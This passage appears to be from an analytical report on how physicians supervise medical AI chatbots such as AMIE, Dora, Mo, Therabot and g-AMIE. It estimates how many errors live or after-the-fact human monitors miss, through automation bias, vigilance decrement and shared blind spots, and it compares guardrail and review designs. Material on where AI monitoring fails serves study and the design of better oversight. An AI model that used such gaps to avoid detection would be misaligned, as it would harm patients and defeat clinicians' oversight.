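Participants were also fairly comfortable with forms and computers. Just over half felt extremely confident filling out medical forms on their own, and 46% gave themselves the highest possible scores for technology skills. Their experience with chatbots varied more. While 37% used one several times a week, 38% used one less than once a month or never. About a quarter had already asked a chatbot about their own health. The sample was not limited to enthusiasts, which is a strength of the trial, but it contained few people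 who struggle to describe a symptom in writing, since they would have had little reason to volunteer for a typed interview.

A trial that enrolls mostly younger patients could underestimate how often supervisors would stop interviews in the clinic. Suppose, using invented rates, that supervisors would stop 1% of interviews with patients under 60 and 5% of interviews with older patients. In a clinic where 55% of patients are over 60, they would stop 3.2% of interviews, or roughly one in thirty. In a trial where only 25% are over 60, the rate would be 2%, and a hundred interviews would have about a 13% chance of passing without any stop. The true difference between age groups could be much smaller, and the AMIE trial has too few older patients to show whether it exists.

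Selection may also have worked against AMIE in one respect. The sickest patients went to emergency care and never reached AMIE, but many people with trivial complaints presumably stayed away from the clinic too. Patients who book an urgent visit and then give up an hour or so for research probably have a problem that bothers them. An AI interviewer open to the general public would get many more people with colds.

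### The effect of being watched

Patients may also have behaved differently because they knew a physician was reading along (the Hawthorne effect). Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may account for some of AMIE's good performance and may have inflated the ratings in surveys and interviews.

Being observed would affect safety through what patients typed, because a language model responds to the text it receives. Observed patients may answer more carefully and stay on the subject, which makes the conversation easier to conduct and a stop less likely. They may also feel less free to end it. No safety stop resulted from a patient's request, even though some sessions were long and the replies became slow enough for the team to change the model. Some patients may have continued out of politeness to the doctor who had helped them log in, or because they were being paid for the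 session.

Observation can also lead patients to withhold facts that bear on their safety. A man who would tell a machine how much he drinks may give a lower figure when a physician is reading his screen. AMIE would then have a less complete history, and the supervisor would see less cause for concern than the man's condition warrants. Other patients may have been more open with a doctor present because they trusted doctors more than software. Many participants doubted AMIE's confidentiality, so the doctor's presence could have affected their candor in either direction.

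Nobody can calculate the size of this effect from the trial, because no patient used AMIE unobserved. A larger sample would not remove it. Three thousand supervised interviews without a stop would lower the statistical upper limit on the stop rate to 0.1%, but every patient would still have typed while a doctor watched.

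## How well watching clinicians detect errors

The zero safety stops in Boston are a count of supervisors' decisions, so they depend on how well the supervisors spotted trouble. Three things have to happen before a stop enters the data. Something in the chat has to warrant a stop, the supervisor has to notice it, and the supervisor has to judge it serious enough to end the interview:

recorded stop rate = rate of events that warrant a stop × chance of noticing × chance of acting once noticed

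The product of the last two factors is the supervisor's sensitivity, the share of stop-worthy events that end in a stop. Dividing the 2.95% limit on recorded stops by this sensitivity gives the limit on stop-worthy events. If supervisors notice half of the events and act on all that they notice, the limit is 2.95% / 0.5 = 5.9%. If they also leave half of what they notice to the debrief instead of stopping the session, the limit doubles to 11.8%.

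| Supervisor's sensitivity | Upper limit on stop-worthy events | Events in 1,452 visits at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.95% | 43 |
| 80% | 3.7% | 54 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 86 |
| One third | 8.9% | 129 |
| 25% | 11.8% | 171 |

These figures are upper limits on the event rate, not estimates of it. Either a flawless agent or an inattentive supervisor could produce zero stops. A larger trial cannot make up for not knowing the supervisors' sensitivity, because the team can't tell how large the trial needs to be. Lowering the limit to 1 event in 1,000 interviews would take about 2,995 interviews without a stop if supervisors catch every event, and about 5,990 if they catch half.

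Supervisors may fail to notice an error, or they may notice it and decide not to intervene. In the lymphoma case, the supervisor almost certainly saw the word on the screen, so letting the chat continue was a judgement. A question that AMIE never asked is easy to overlook. Some errors can't be detected by anyone watching live. For example, only the later chart review showed that AMIE's list had missed the eventual diagnosis in 10 cases.

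### Experiments on doctors who check AI output

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch an AI system's mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that this assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. The main worry is automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contradictory information, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A supervisor who doesn't step in when an AI interviewer leaves out a needed question makes an error of omission.

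Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest in content to the Boston chats. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

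PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and that on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Severe errors were not reliably easier to catch, since only five doctors flagged the child with ketoacidosis. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least a fifth must therefore have edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so careless clicking does not explain all the misses. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

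If the Boston supervisors had done no better than Biro's doctors, the limit on stop-worthy events would be close to 9%. There are good reasons to expect they did better. Biro's doctors had a stack of messages to answer, and the AI's drafts saved them effort, whereas the Boston supervisors had no replies to write and a real patient on the call. On the other hand, Biro's doctors could reread a draft as often as they liked and correct it with a few keystrokes, whereas a supervisor has to follow a live conversation and interrupt a patient to act on a suspicion. The simulation also counted doctors as having missed the outdated vaccine advice if they saw it but thought it unimportant, so its results reflect both whether doctors noticed an error and whether they acted on it.

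Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan, following the protocol that Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trust or Verify?*. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the group whose suggestions had no planted errors.

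The effect of reading a wrong suggestion was probably larger than this difference, because half of the suggestions in the affected group were sound and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it. The trial also tested doctors who had to reach a diagnosis themselves, with the AI as an adviser. A supervisor faces a similar problem only at the end of the chat, when AMIE shows its list and the supervisor has to decide whether it omits something dangerous.

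Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

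Reading an X-ray image is very different from reading a chat, but the radiologists' run of correct suggestions resembles what a supervisor sees. A physician who has watched ten sensible interviews has good reason to expect the eleventh to be sensible too. The Boston supervisors' experience is an advantage, but judging by the radiologists' figures, it would not be enough to ensure that they caught errors.

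### Live conversations and shared mistakes

Few researchers have studied automation bias during consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, an AI assistant listened and showed its suggestions on the screen, while in the other 120 it produced suggestions that the doctor never saw.

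With the display on, the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's own first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). With the display off, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 (40%). After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (interval −3 to +37), so it could be due to chance. The assistant also helped doctors, raising the share of consultations in which their three best guesses included the right diagnosis from 65% to 75%. Staff of the company that makes the assistant co-wrote the study, and the cases chosen were unusually difficult.

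The 40% matters more for supervision. Those doctors reached the wrong answer without seeing the software's suggestion, presumably because the same features of the case misled both. A supervisor who follows AMIE's questions sees the same evidence in the same order, and may find the same wrong explanation convincing even without automation bias. Reminding supervisors to be sceptical would not help much with this kind of error. Catching it would take someone with other information, such as the patient's medical chart.

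Error detection also depends on how easily a doctor can check a statement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises research in which people deferred more to an algorithm as its output became harder to verify. In Boston, a supervisor could check the wrongly dated operation against the patient's account a few lines up. It is much harder to check, while the patient is typing, whether a list of seven possible diseases is missing one.

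*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether specialists copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that doctors seeing real patients keep using their own judgement, although other evidence points towards deference. The trial also compared all the notes together, so it could have missed a few bad suggestions that doctors accepted.

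### Attention when almost nothing happens

Automation bias affects how supervisors judge messages they have read, but supervisors can also stop reading closely. Psychologists have studied this lapse in attention since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth ran experiments for the Royal Air Force on the task radar operators faced in spotting rare signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

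Biro and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to their doctors. In a passage quoted by Medical Economics, they argue that complacency grows with a system's reliability, so the many sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". Their experiment was not designed to test this, and 18 messages is a short stretch of monitoring. If they are right, though, supervisors may get worse at catching the remaining errors as the agent improves.

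Events that warranted a stop would have been far rarer in Boston than the errors in Biro's study, which appeared in 4 of 18 drafts. If one interview in a hundred contained such an event, a supervisor with 14 completed interviews would have had about a 13% chance of seeing one. At that rate, most supervisors would have finished the study without seeing such an event or getting feedback on whether they would catch one.

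Physicians should find it easier to stay attentive to a chat than to a dial, because a conversation about symptoms interests them, the messages require reading, and each patient is new. The workload was also light, at roughly two sessions per supervisor each month, whereas radar operators stood watch day after day. The riskiest moments were probably the pauses when an older patient typed slowly or AMIE took a long time to reply. Supervisors had their cameras off and might have used the wait to answer email. Brodeur and colleagues do not describe any check on whether supervisors were reading throughout.

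A clinic that employed physicians to watch chats all day would lose the advantage of the light workload. It might compensate by showing them cues about the AI's reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). A supervisor could have a similar light on a separate screen, but a green light beside a wrong message might make the error harder to catch, and the models that set the light may make the same mistakes as the agent.

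### What the later ratings of AMIE's chats can catch

Unlike most of the doctors in these experiments, the Boston supervisors had trained for this role and had one task and one patient at a time. Their three remarks included one about a possible emergency that had not been ruled out, the kind of omission that automation bias tends to make people miss. Their sensitivity was therefore above zero, but three remarks are too few to estimate it.

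For each of the 98 analysed chats, three physicians who had not supervised it later rated the transcript separately. They could read at their own pace, go back, and compare AMIE's summary with what the patient had typed. This makes a later reader better than a live observer at finding contradictions between distant parts of a chat and noticing which subjects never came up.

The ratings did reveal such gaps. Brodeur and colleagues report unfavourable scores for how AMIE asked about past illnesses in two chats, family history in four and medicines in one. None of the three supervisor remarks in the March preprint concerned family history or medicines, so the readers found weaknesses that supervisors had not noticed or not thought worth raising. On patient welfare, where the lowest score means the AI caused discomfort and jeopardised safety, 96 chats received the top score, one the next best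 and one the middle score. If AMIE had openly endangered many patients, these scores would almost certainly be lower.

The readers' ratings still do not repeat the supervisors' decision, because nobody asked the readers whether they would have stopped the chat. They rated how thoroughly AMIE took the history, how clearly and accurately it explained things, and how much empathy it showed. A chat can score well on all of these and still contain a sentence that should have ended it. The readers also were not blind to the outcome, because a transcript that runs to its normal end shows that no supervisor stopped the chat. Some readers were also supervisors, so the two groups probably had similar ideas of what is serious.

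Each chat's score was the median of three ratings, which weakens the check further by discarding a lone dissenting score. If one reader spots a dangerous sentence and gives the lowest score while the other two miss it and give the highest, the median is the highest score. Suppose each reader independently has a 50% chance of noticing a given error. At least one of the three will notice it 87.5% of the time, but the median will reflect it only if two or more do, which happens 50% of the time. A median is sensible for summarizing quality, where one harsh grader shouldn't decide the result, but for rare dangers it would be more useful to take the lowest score and then discuss every chat in which one reader flagged a danger.

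One known error allows a rough test of whether the ratings reveal errors. According to TechTarget, the trial's single hallucination, very likely the wrongly dated operation, occurred in one of the 98 analysed chats. For the accuracy of AMIE's explanations, 93 of those chats received the top median score, two the next best, and three no score. The chat with the hallucination therefore either scored well on accuracy or had no accuracy score, so the published ratings would not have led anyone to the error. The raters may have thought the date trivial, or not regarded it as part of an explanation.

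### Three ways to measure detection

A research team can measure a supervisor's sensitivity before or during a trial. The most direct method is to rehearse with an actor as the patient and a script of agent replies that contains known errors, while the supervisor watches as they would in the trial. The team can't do this with real patients, who might believe the errors. The supervisor should mark everything that seems wrong and, separately, everything that would justify a stop, so that the team can distinguish errors the supervisor missed from those they noticed but chose not to act on.

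Suppose seven supervisors each watch chats containing six planted dangers, and together they stop 30 of the 42. Their sensitivity is about 71%, with a plausible range from 55% to 84%. Dividing the 2.95% limit by this sensitivity raises it to 4.1%, or to 5.4% at the bottom of the range. These adjusted limits will be too low if the supervisors expect errors because they know it is a rehearsal. Most of the rehearsal chats should therefore contain no errors, which makes the exercise realistic but requires supervisors to watch more chats.

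Two supervisors can also judge the same chat independently. The second can watch a screen recording at its original speed, so that both face the same time pressure. In a hypothetical example, each supervisor flags 6 of 100 chats, including 3 that both flag. They agree on 94 chats, but 91 of those are chats that neither flagged. Of the 9 chats that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only 3. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Double judging tests whether the threshold for stopping depends on who is on duty, but it can't show how much both supervisors miss.

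An independent review of the transcripts can give an estimate of that. Say a supervisor flags 6 errors during a set of chats. A later reader, who does not know which ones the supervisor flagged, finds 8, and 4 errors are on both lists. The reader found 4 of the supervisor's 6, or two-thirds. If the reader finds two-thirds of all errors, the 8 on the reader's list are two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = 6 × 8 / 4 = 12

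The two of them found 10 different errors (6 + 8 − 4) and both missed an estimated 2 more, for a total of about 12. The supervisor's estimated sensitivity to errors is therefore 6 of 12, or 50%. Biologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small. An overlap of 3 instead of 4 would raise the estimated total to 16, and an overlap of 5 would lower it to 9.6.

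The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the reader is as likely to find an error the supervisor missed as one the supervisor caught. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. If there are really 20 errors, 4 obvious and 16 subtle, both physicians might find the 4 obvious ones, while the supervisor also finds 2 subtle errors and the reader finds 4 different ones. The lists again contain 6 and 8 errors with 4 in common, and the estimate is again 12, but the supervisor's true sensitivity is 30%. When two physicians have similar training and tend to miss the same errors, the estimate of total errors is more likely to be too low than too high. A reader from another hospital, or one with access to the patient's chart, would reduce the problem.

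The method cannot use safety stops if there were none, because the formula would divide zero by zero. It needs smaller errors, like those that prompted the supervisors' remarks, and the team has to assume that sensitivity to small errors is related to sensitivity to grave ones. Grave errors are presumably easier to notice, though 15 of Biro's 20 doctors missed a child's ketoacidosis. The Boston team could still try this because it stored the transcripts. Physicians from outside the hospital would list every error they find in the 98 chats, and someone would compare their lists with any notes the supervisors made at the time.

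## Oversight arrangements in other trials and systems

In Boston, the supervisor and the patient read each of AMIE's messages at the same time. Other teams have had clinicians review messages either before or after the patient receives them. The timing of this review largely determines which mistakes the clinician can prevent and how long the patient waits for advice.

### Live supervision by telephone

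Dora, an automated telephone interviewer made by the British company Ufonia, calls patients about three weeks after cataract surgery. It asks about five symptoms (redness, pain, trouble with vision, new floaters and flashing lights) and recommends either discharge or a review by a clinician. It doesn't propose diagnoses, so its task is narrower than AMIE's.

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) tested Dora on 202 real patients from hospitals in Oxford and London. An ophthalmologist listened to every call and could take over. The ophthalmologist also decided, without seeing Dora's conclusions, whether each symptom mattered and whether the patient needed a review, and this decision determined the patient's care. The trial therefore has a second opinion on almost every call, including those that went smoothly,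 whereas a supervisor in Boston who stayed silent recorded only that no interruption had occurred.

Dora completed 195 of the 202 calls on its own. Three of the other seven ended while Dora was checking the patient's identity, two during the symptom questions and two after them. These seven calls are the closest figure to a count of interventions, but the trial's flow chart shows only the stage at which each call ended. It doesn't distinguish calls that the ophthalmologist took over from calls in which the patient hung up.

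Dora and the ophthalmologist disagreed in 22 of the 195 completed calls (11%). In 18 of them, Dora recommended a review for a patient whom the ophthalmologist would have discharged. In the other four, Dora would have discharged a patient whom the ophthalmologist wanted reviewed. A clinician phoned those four patients, and none turned out to need a review.

Most disagreements arose because Dora transcribed or interpreted an answer incorrectly, especially a mixed one such as "no, yes". Dora failed to get a usable answer to 47 of 995 symptom questions, while ophthalmologists listening to the same calls failed on 10. A human listener is clearly useful when speech recognition is the weak point, but this benefit would not carry over to AMIE, which uses typed chat.

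The ophthalmologists and Dora also missed some of the same problems. Of the 113 patients whom both would have discharged, 11 later needed an unexpected change of treatment. In most of these cases, an eye examination had found traces of inflammation that the patient could not feel and that doctors often leave untreated. The London hospital examined all 37 patients whom Dora would have discharged, and seven needed a change of treatment at a planned visit. Oxford saw only about half of its 80 and found three who needed one. Supervisors cannot detect signs by listening if they are visible only under a microscope, so the number of known misses depended on how many patients the hospitals examined.

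The trial had only two supervisors, one for each hospital, and their initials match those of two authors affiliated with Ufonia. None of the patients had an infection inside the eye or a detached retina, the complications that would matter most, so the trial can't show whether Dora or its supervisors would recognise them. One participant with autism completed the call but said afterwards that the whole experience had been extremely distressing.

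Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested Dora with 105 patients in a Dutch trial, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*. Clinicians listened to recordings of the calls instead of listening live. The trial relied on ordinary care to protect patients, who also had a clinician's phone call or hospital visit after one week and an eye examination after four. In the first week, two patients mentioned new floaters, but Dora did not register the answer and asked again. Both then said no, and Dora recorded no floaters. A clinician could identify the error from the recording, but one listening live could have asked the patients which answer was right.

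The examination at four weeks found four patients with problems that Dora had not identified. Three had inflammation without symptoms, and the fourth had double vision caused by the eye not under follow-up. The clinician who reviewed the recordings heard no symptoms that Dora had missed, so better detection of symptoms would probably not have helped.

Ufonia's customers have since moved away from live supervision. Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians' time*, citing the BBC, reports more than 12,000 calls in a year and use at nine UK hospital trusts. According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, clinicians there receive a structured report with a pass or fail recommendation. A planned trial will use a large language model for the conversation but leave the pass or fail decision to fixed rules. Meinert and colleagues calculated a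 saving of about £35 per patient in staff costs for a service in which clinicians call back only some patients. They assumed that no ophthalmologist listens in, and they left out the price of Dora.

### Review within fifteen minutes

Mo is a chatbot that the French health insurer Alan added to a chat service in which doctors answer members' medical questions. Unlike Dora, Mo gives advice. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks of its use with real patients in autumn 2024.

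A general practitioner (GP) had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes. The lowest of the four ratings hid the message from the patient, although the patient could still see that something had been there. The GP then had to take over. The GP could also stop Mo at any other time, and it did not resume after that. After the conversation, the GP read all of it and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. Mo operated only between 9 am and 11 pm, when doctors were on duty.

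The GPs rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively and 45 (3.6%) as poor, and they hid three. About 1% of the messages are missing from these figures, perhaps because nobody rated them. The GPs also assessed each of the 298 completed conversations as a whole. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one, but judged none dangerous overall.

Lizée and colleagues report that the three hidden messages harmed nobody, but they don't explain what was wrong with the messages. Another clinic would need that information most, because a wrong dose, a missed emergency and an answer to the wrong question would each need a different fix. Lizée and colleagues also don't report separately how often a GP stopped Mo without hiding a message.

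Mo handled easier cases than the service as a whole. It set aside 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. Alan then offered Mo to about half of the remaining patients. Of the 340 who accepted, 42 dropped out before the end. If conversations that a GP took over counted as dropouts, the overall ratings would leave out some of Mo's worst.

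The GPs who rated Mo also supervised it and worked for the service that had introduced it. Five of the paper's six authors are Alan employees who receive stock options. The ratings may still be right, but the GPs hid three messages, and an outside physician reading the same transcripts might have hidden more.

### Monitoring a chatbot over several weeks

Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, provides therapy and does not diagnose, so only its oversight is relevant here. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with real patients and published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*). The team enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating and gave 106 of them access to Therabot (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise*, 2025).

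Staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants to correct any inappropriate ones, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* adds that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, which would be difficult to keep up in a large service.

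*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. Staff also made 13 corrections after inappropriate replies from the chatbot, Therabot, such as medical advice. Separating the two counts is useful because the interventions mainly reflect how ill the participants were, while the corrections reflect mistakes by the software. A trial of a diagnostic dialogue agent could report its interventions in the same way.

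Staff intervened 28 times among 106 people, or about 26 times per 100 participants. About 101 of them used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total, so staff intervened about once for every 900 participant messages. The rate per participant helps a clinic plan its staffing, and the rate per message gives a rough idea of how often someone reading the messages would come across a problem.

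### Harm before the reviewer reads

Checking a message after it is sent protects the patient only if the clinician reads it before the patient acts on it. Suppose a woman on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can take aspirin for a headache, and it wrongly answers yes. If she has the tablets in her hand, she may take two within a minute. A GP who hides the message ten minutes later can warn her to watch for bleeding and not to take more, but can't undo the dose. If she plans to buy aspirin the next day, the ten-minute delay does no harm.

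Under the 15-minute limit, a patient could finish a conversation with Mo before the GP had to review Mo's first message. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, so each exchange took about 1.3 minutes, and a conversation with roughly four messages from Mo could end in five or six minutes. The GPs may well have been much quicker than the limit required, but Lizée and colleagues report no review times.

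In ordinary chats with Alan's doctors, patients typically waited 4.8 minutes for a reply and took 2.8 minutes to answer. The faster pace with Mo may be a sign of engagement, as Lizée and colleagues interpret it, but it also gives a reviewer less time to catch a mistake, and a patient who answers within a minute has had little time to doubt what they read.

An early error can also distort the rest of the conversation. If a chatbot wrongly attributes a patient's dizziness to an ear problem at the start, its next questions may all be about the ears. A reviewer who spots this a few minutes later has to correct the advice and ask the questions the chatbot skipped. Mo's GPs were well placed to do this because they had to contact the patient anyway.

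Delay is more dangerous when the risk comes from the patient's condition than from a wrong reply. A person who writes to a therapy chatbot about suicide needs help immediately, even if the chatbot responds perfectly. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes Therabot's oversight as partly automated, with escalation to a clinician possible within minutes. That is much better than a daily check of the transcripts, but it works only if the software detects the danger and someone is available to answer.

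### Advice held for approval

Vedadi and colleagues' system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), avoids the problem of patients acting on unchecked advice. It takes the patient's history by text chat but is not supposed to give advice about that patient's case. It then writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until this review is done, which can be hours after the chat.

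The guardrail is a second AI component that checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn so that the chat doesn't become too slow. This check is necessary because patients ask what is wrong with them, and a system trained to be helpful may answer. In one test, an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer. G-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it could not provide a diagnosis.

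All the evidence on g-AMIE comes from consultations with actors playing patients. They acted out each of 60 cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had taken the history.

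G-AMIE did better on most measures. After the physicians' review, its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. Physicians in particular are used to discussing diagnoses while they take a history, and having to hold back that discussion probably makes them take the history less well.

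### What the guardrail let through

An evaluator judged that g-AMIE had kept to the rule against giving medical advice in 54 of 60 conversations (90%). The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 55 and the early-career physicians in 43. None of g-AMIE's six possible lapses was a definite case of medical advice. In one example, g-AMIE told a patient that keeping a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is literally advice but seems very unlikely to hurt anyone.

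The 90% figure is uncertain for two reasons. With six lapses in 60 conversations, the true lapse rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 21%. Only one evaluator judged each conversation, and people don't always agree on what counts as individual advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE dialogues, they agreed 80% of the time.

A more serious limit is that the guardrail checks only for forbidden advice, so it can't detect a question that g-AMIE failed to ask. The physician could discover the omission only by checking the transcript for it. For each case, the examiners had listed ten warning signs worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues reasonably point out that a good clinician would not ask about all ten.

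The guardrail also did not prevent mistakes in the notes. G-AMIE's notes contained confabulations (false or missing details) at a rate of 12.5%, slightly below the rates at which the two groups of clinicians misremembered facts. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who relied on the note alone could have missed the error, but the transcript was on the same screen. Vedadi and colleagues report that interviews and examples suggested the reviewers consistently corrected such errors.

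Withholding advice creates a risk in an emergency. Vedadi and colleagues define individual advice to include referrals and other interventions tailored to the patient. Read literally, the rule against giving such advice would stop the system from telling a man with new chest pressure to call an ambulance. A clinic using such a system would need an explicit exception for emergencies and an alert that reaches a clinician at once, because ordinary review might not happen for hours.

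### What the physician's approval added

The reviewing physicians accepted g-AMIE's draft message in 56 of the 60 cases, with or without edits, and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. They often edited the material first, so the acceptance rate understates how much they intervened. They believed that a clinically significant change was needed in 40% of the sections they reviewed across all three groups, and in half of the plans in g-AMIE's notes. The reviewers often added tests or recommended a higher level of care, changes that can protect a patient from undertriage.

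Independent evaluators rated the editing less favourably, judging that the physician's changes improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of 60 cases and reduced it in 13. They considered the physician's final decision appropriate in half of g-AMIE's cases, and usually criticised the physician for not editing the notes properly. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewing physicians and the evaluators may have had different ideas of a good note. For example, the reviewers often deleted g-AMIE's reasoning for brevity, and an evaluator might have wanted it kept. But the result also fits the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts they were supposed to correct. A physician's signature is therefore better evidence that someone took responsibility for the advice than that the advice is right.

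The reviewers needed about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full text consultations in an earlier AMIE study, a considerable saving compared with live supervision. But the two figures come from separate studies, and reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. The reviewers found reviewing demanding and wanted an easier way to contact the patient directly. Without one, a single unanswered question can force them to either approve an uncertain message or order a whole new consultation.

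### Virtual urgent care with a physician visit

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the United States, patients complete an AI interview before a video visit with a physician. The software, made by K Health, asks an average of 25 questions in five minutes. It then suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals to the physician, who speaks with every patient and makes the decisions. Patients receive some information about conditions with related symptoms before the visit, whereas g-AMIE is supposed to withhold such information.

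*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits by real patients in the summer of 2024. The physician's decisions matched the AI's recommendations in 262 visits (56.8%). A visit counted as a match only if the diagnosis group, prescriptions, tests and referrals all agreed, so even a different dose of the same drug made it a mismatch.

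In the other 43.2%, the physician's judgement differed from the AI's, but the physician didn't necessarily overrule it. Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how often they did. Like the 11% in the Dora trial, the figure measures how often two judgements differed and shows little about oversight. It does show that having a physician in the process doesn't guarantee that the physician reads the AI's output.

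Four physicians later reviewed all the mismatched visits and a sample of the others. After weighting the sample, Zeltzer and colleagues found that the reviewers rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. The difference could be due to chance. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, K Health employees took part in the review, and the company paid for the study.

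The reasons for their ratings are more useful than the totals. Physicians sometimes overlooked warning signs, such as eye pain in a patient who wears contact lenses. The AI sometimes sent people to the emergency department unnecessarily, or relied on a history that changed once the patient spoke to a doctor. Some patients, for example, gave contradictory accounts of whether they were short of breath. A reviewer who only approves a written draft would miss these changes because they emerge in conversation.

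Zeltzer and colleagues also excluded 133 visits in which the software had withheld its recommendations. It does this when the chance that the patient needs emergency care is neither clearly high nor clearly low, and suggests only that the physician consider a referral. This seems a sensible precaution, and every such patient still saw a clinician. But because these visits were excluded, the ratings omit many of the cases in which urgency was hardest to judge.

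### When software decides whom to pass on

Hippocratic AI, another American company, uses AI agents to speak with patients about matters such as taking their medicines or recovering after a hospital stay, but not to diagnose them. Vedadi and colleagues describe its system, Polaris, as having several specialised language models that work in the background, one of which monitors the conversation for safety concerns. A nurse can take over only the calls referred to them, so safety depends heavily on the monitoring software.

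Vedadi and colleagues do not report the number of handoffs, which would be hard to interpret. If the software passes 2% of calls to a nurse, many of those may be false alarms, and the software may still have failed to recognise another patient's breathlessness. To measure the misses, nurses would have to listen to a random sample of the calls it did not pass on.

### Why the intervention rates cannot be ranked

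The table shows what each clinician could do and how often something happened. AMIE's Boston figures come from the March preprint.

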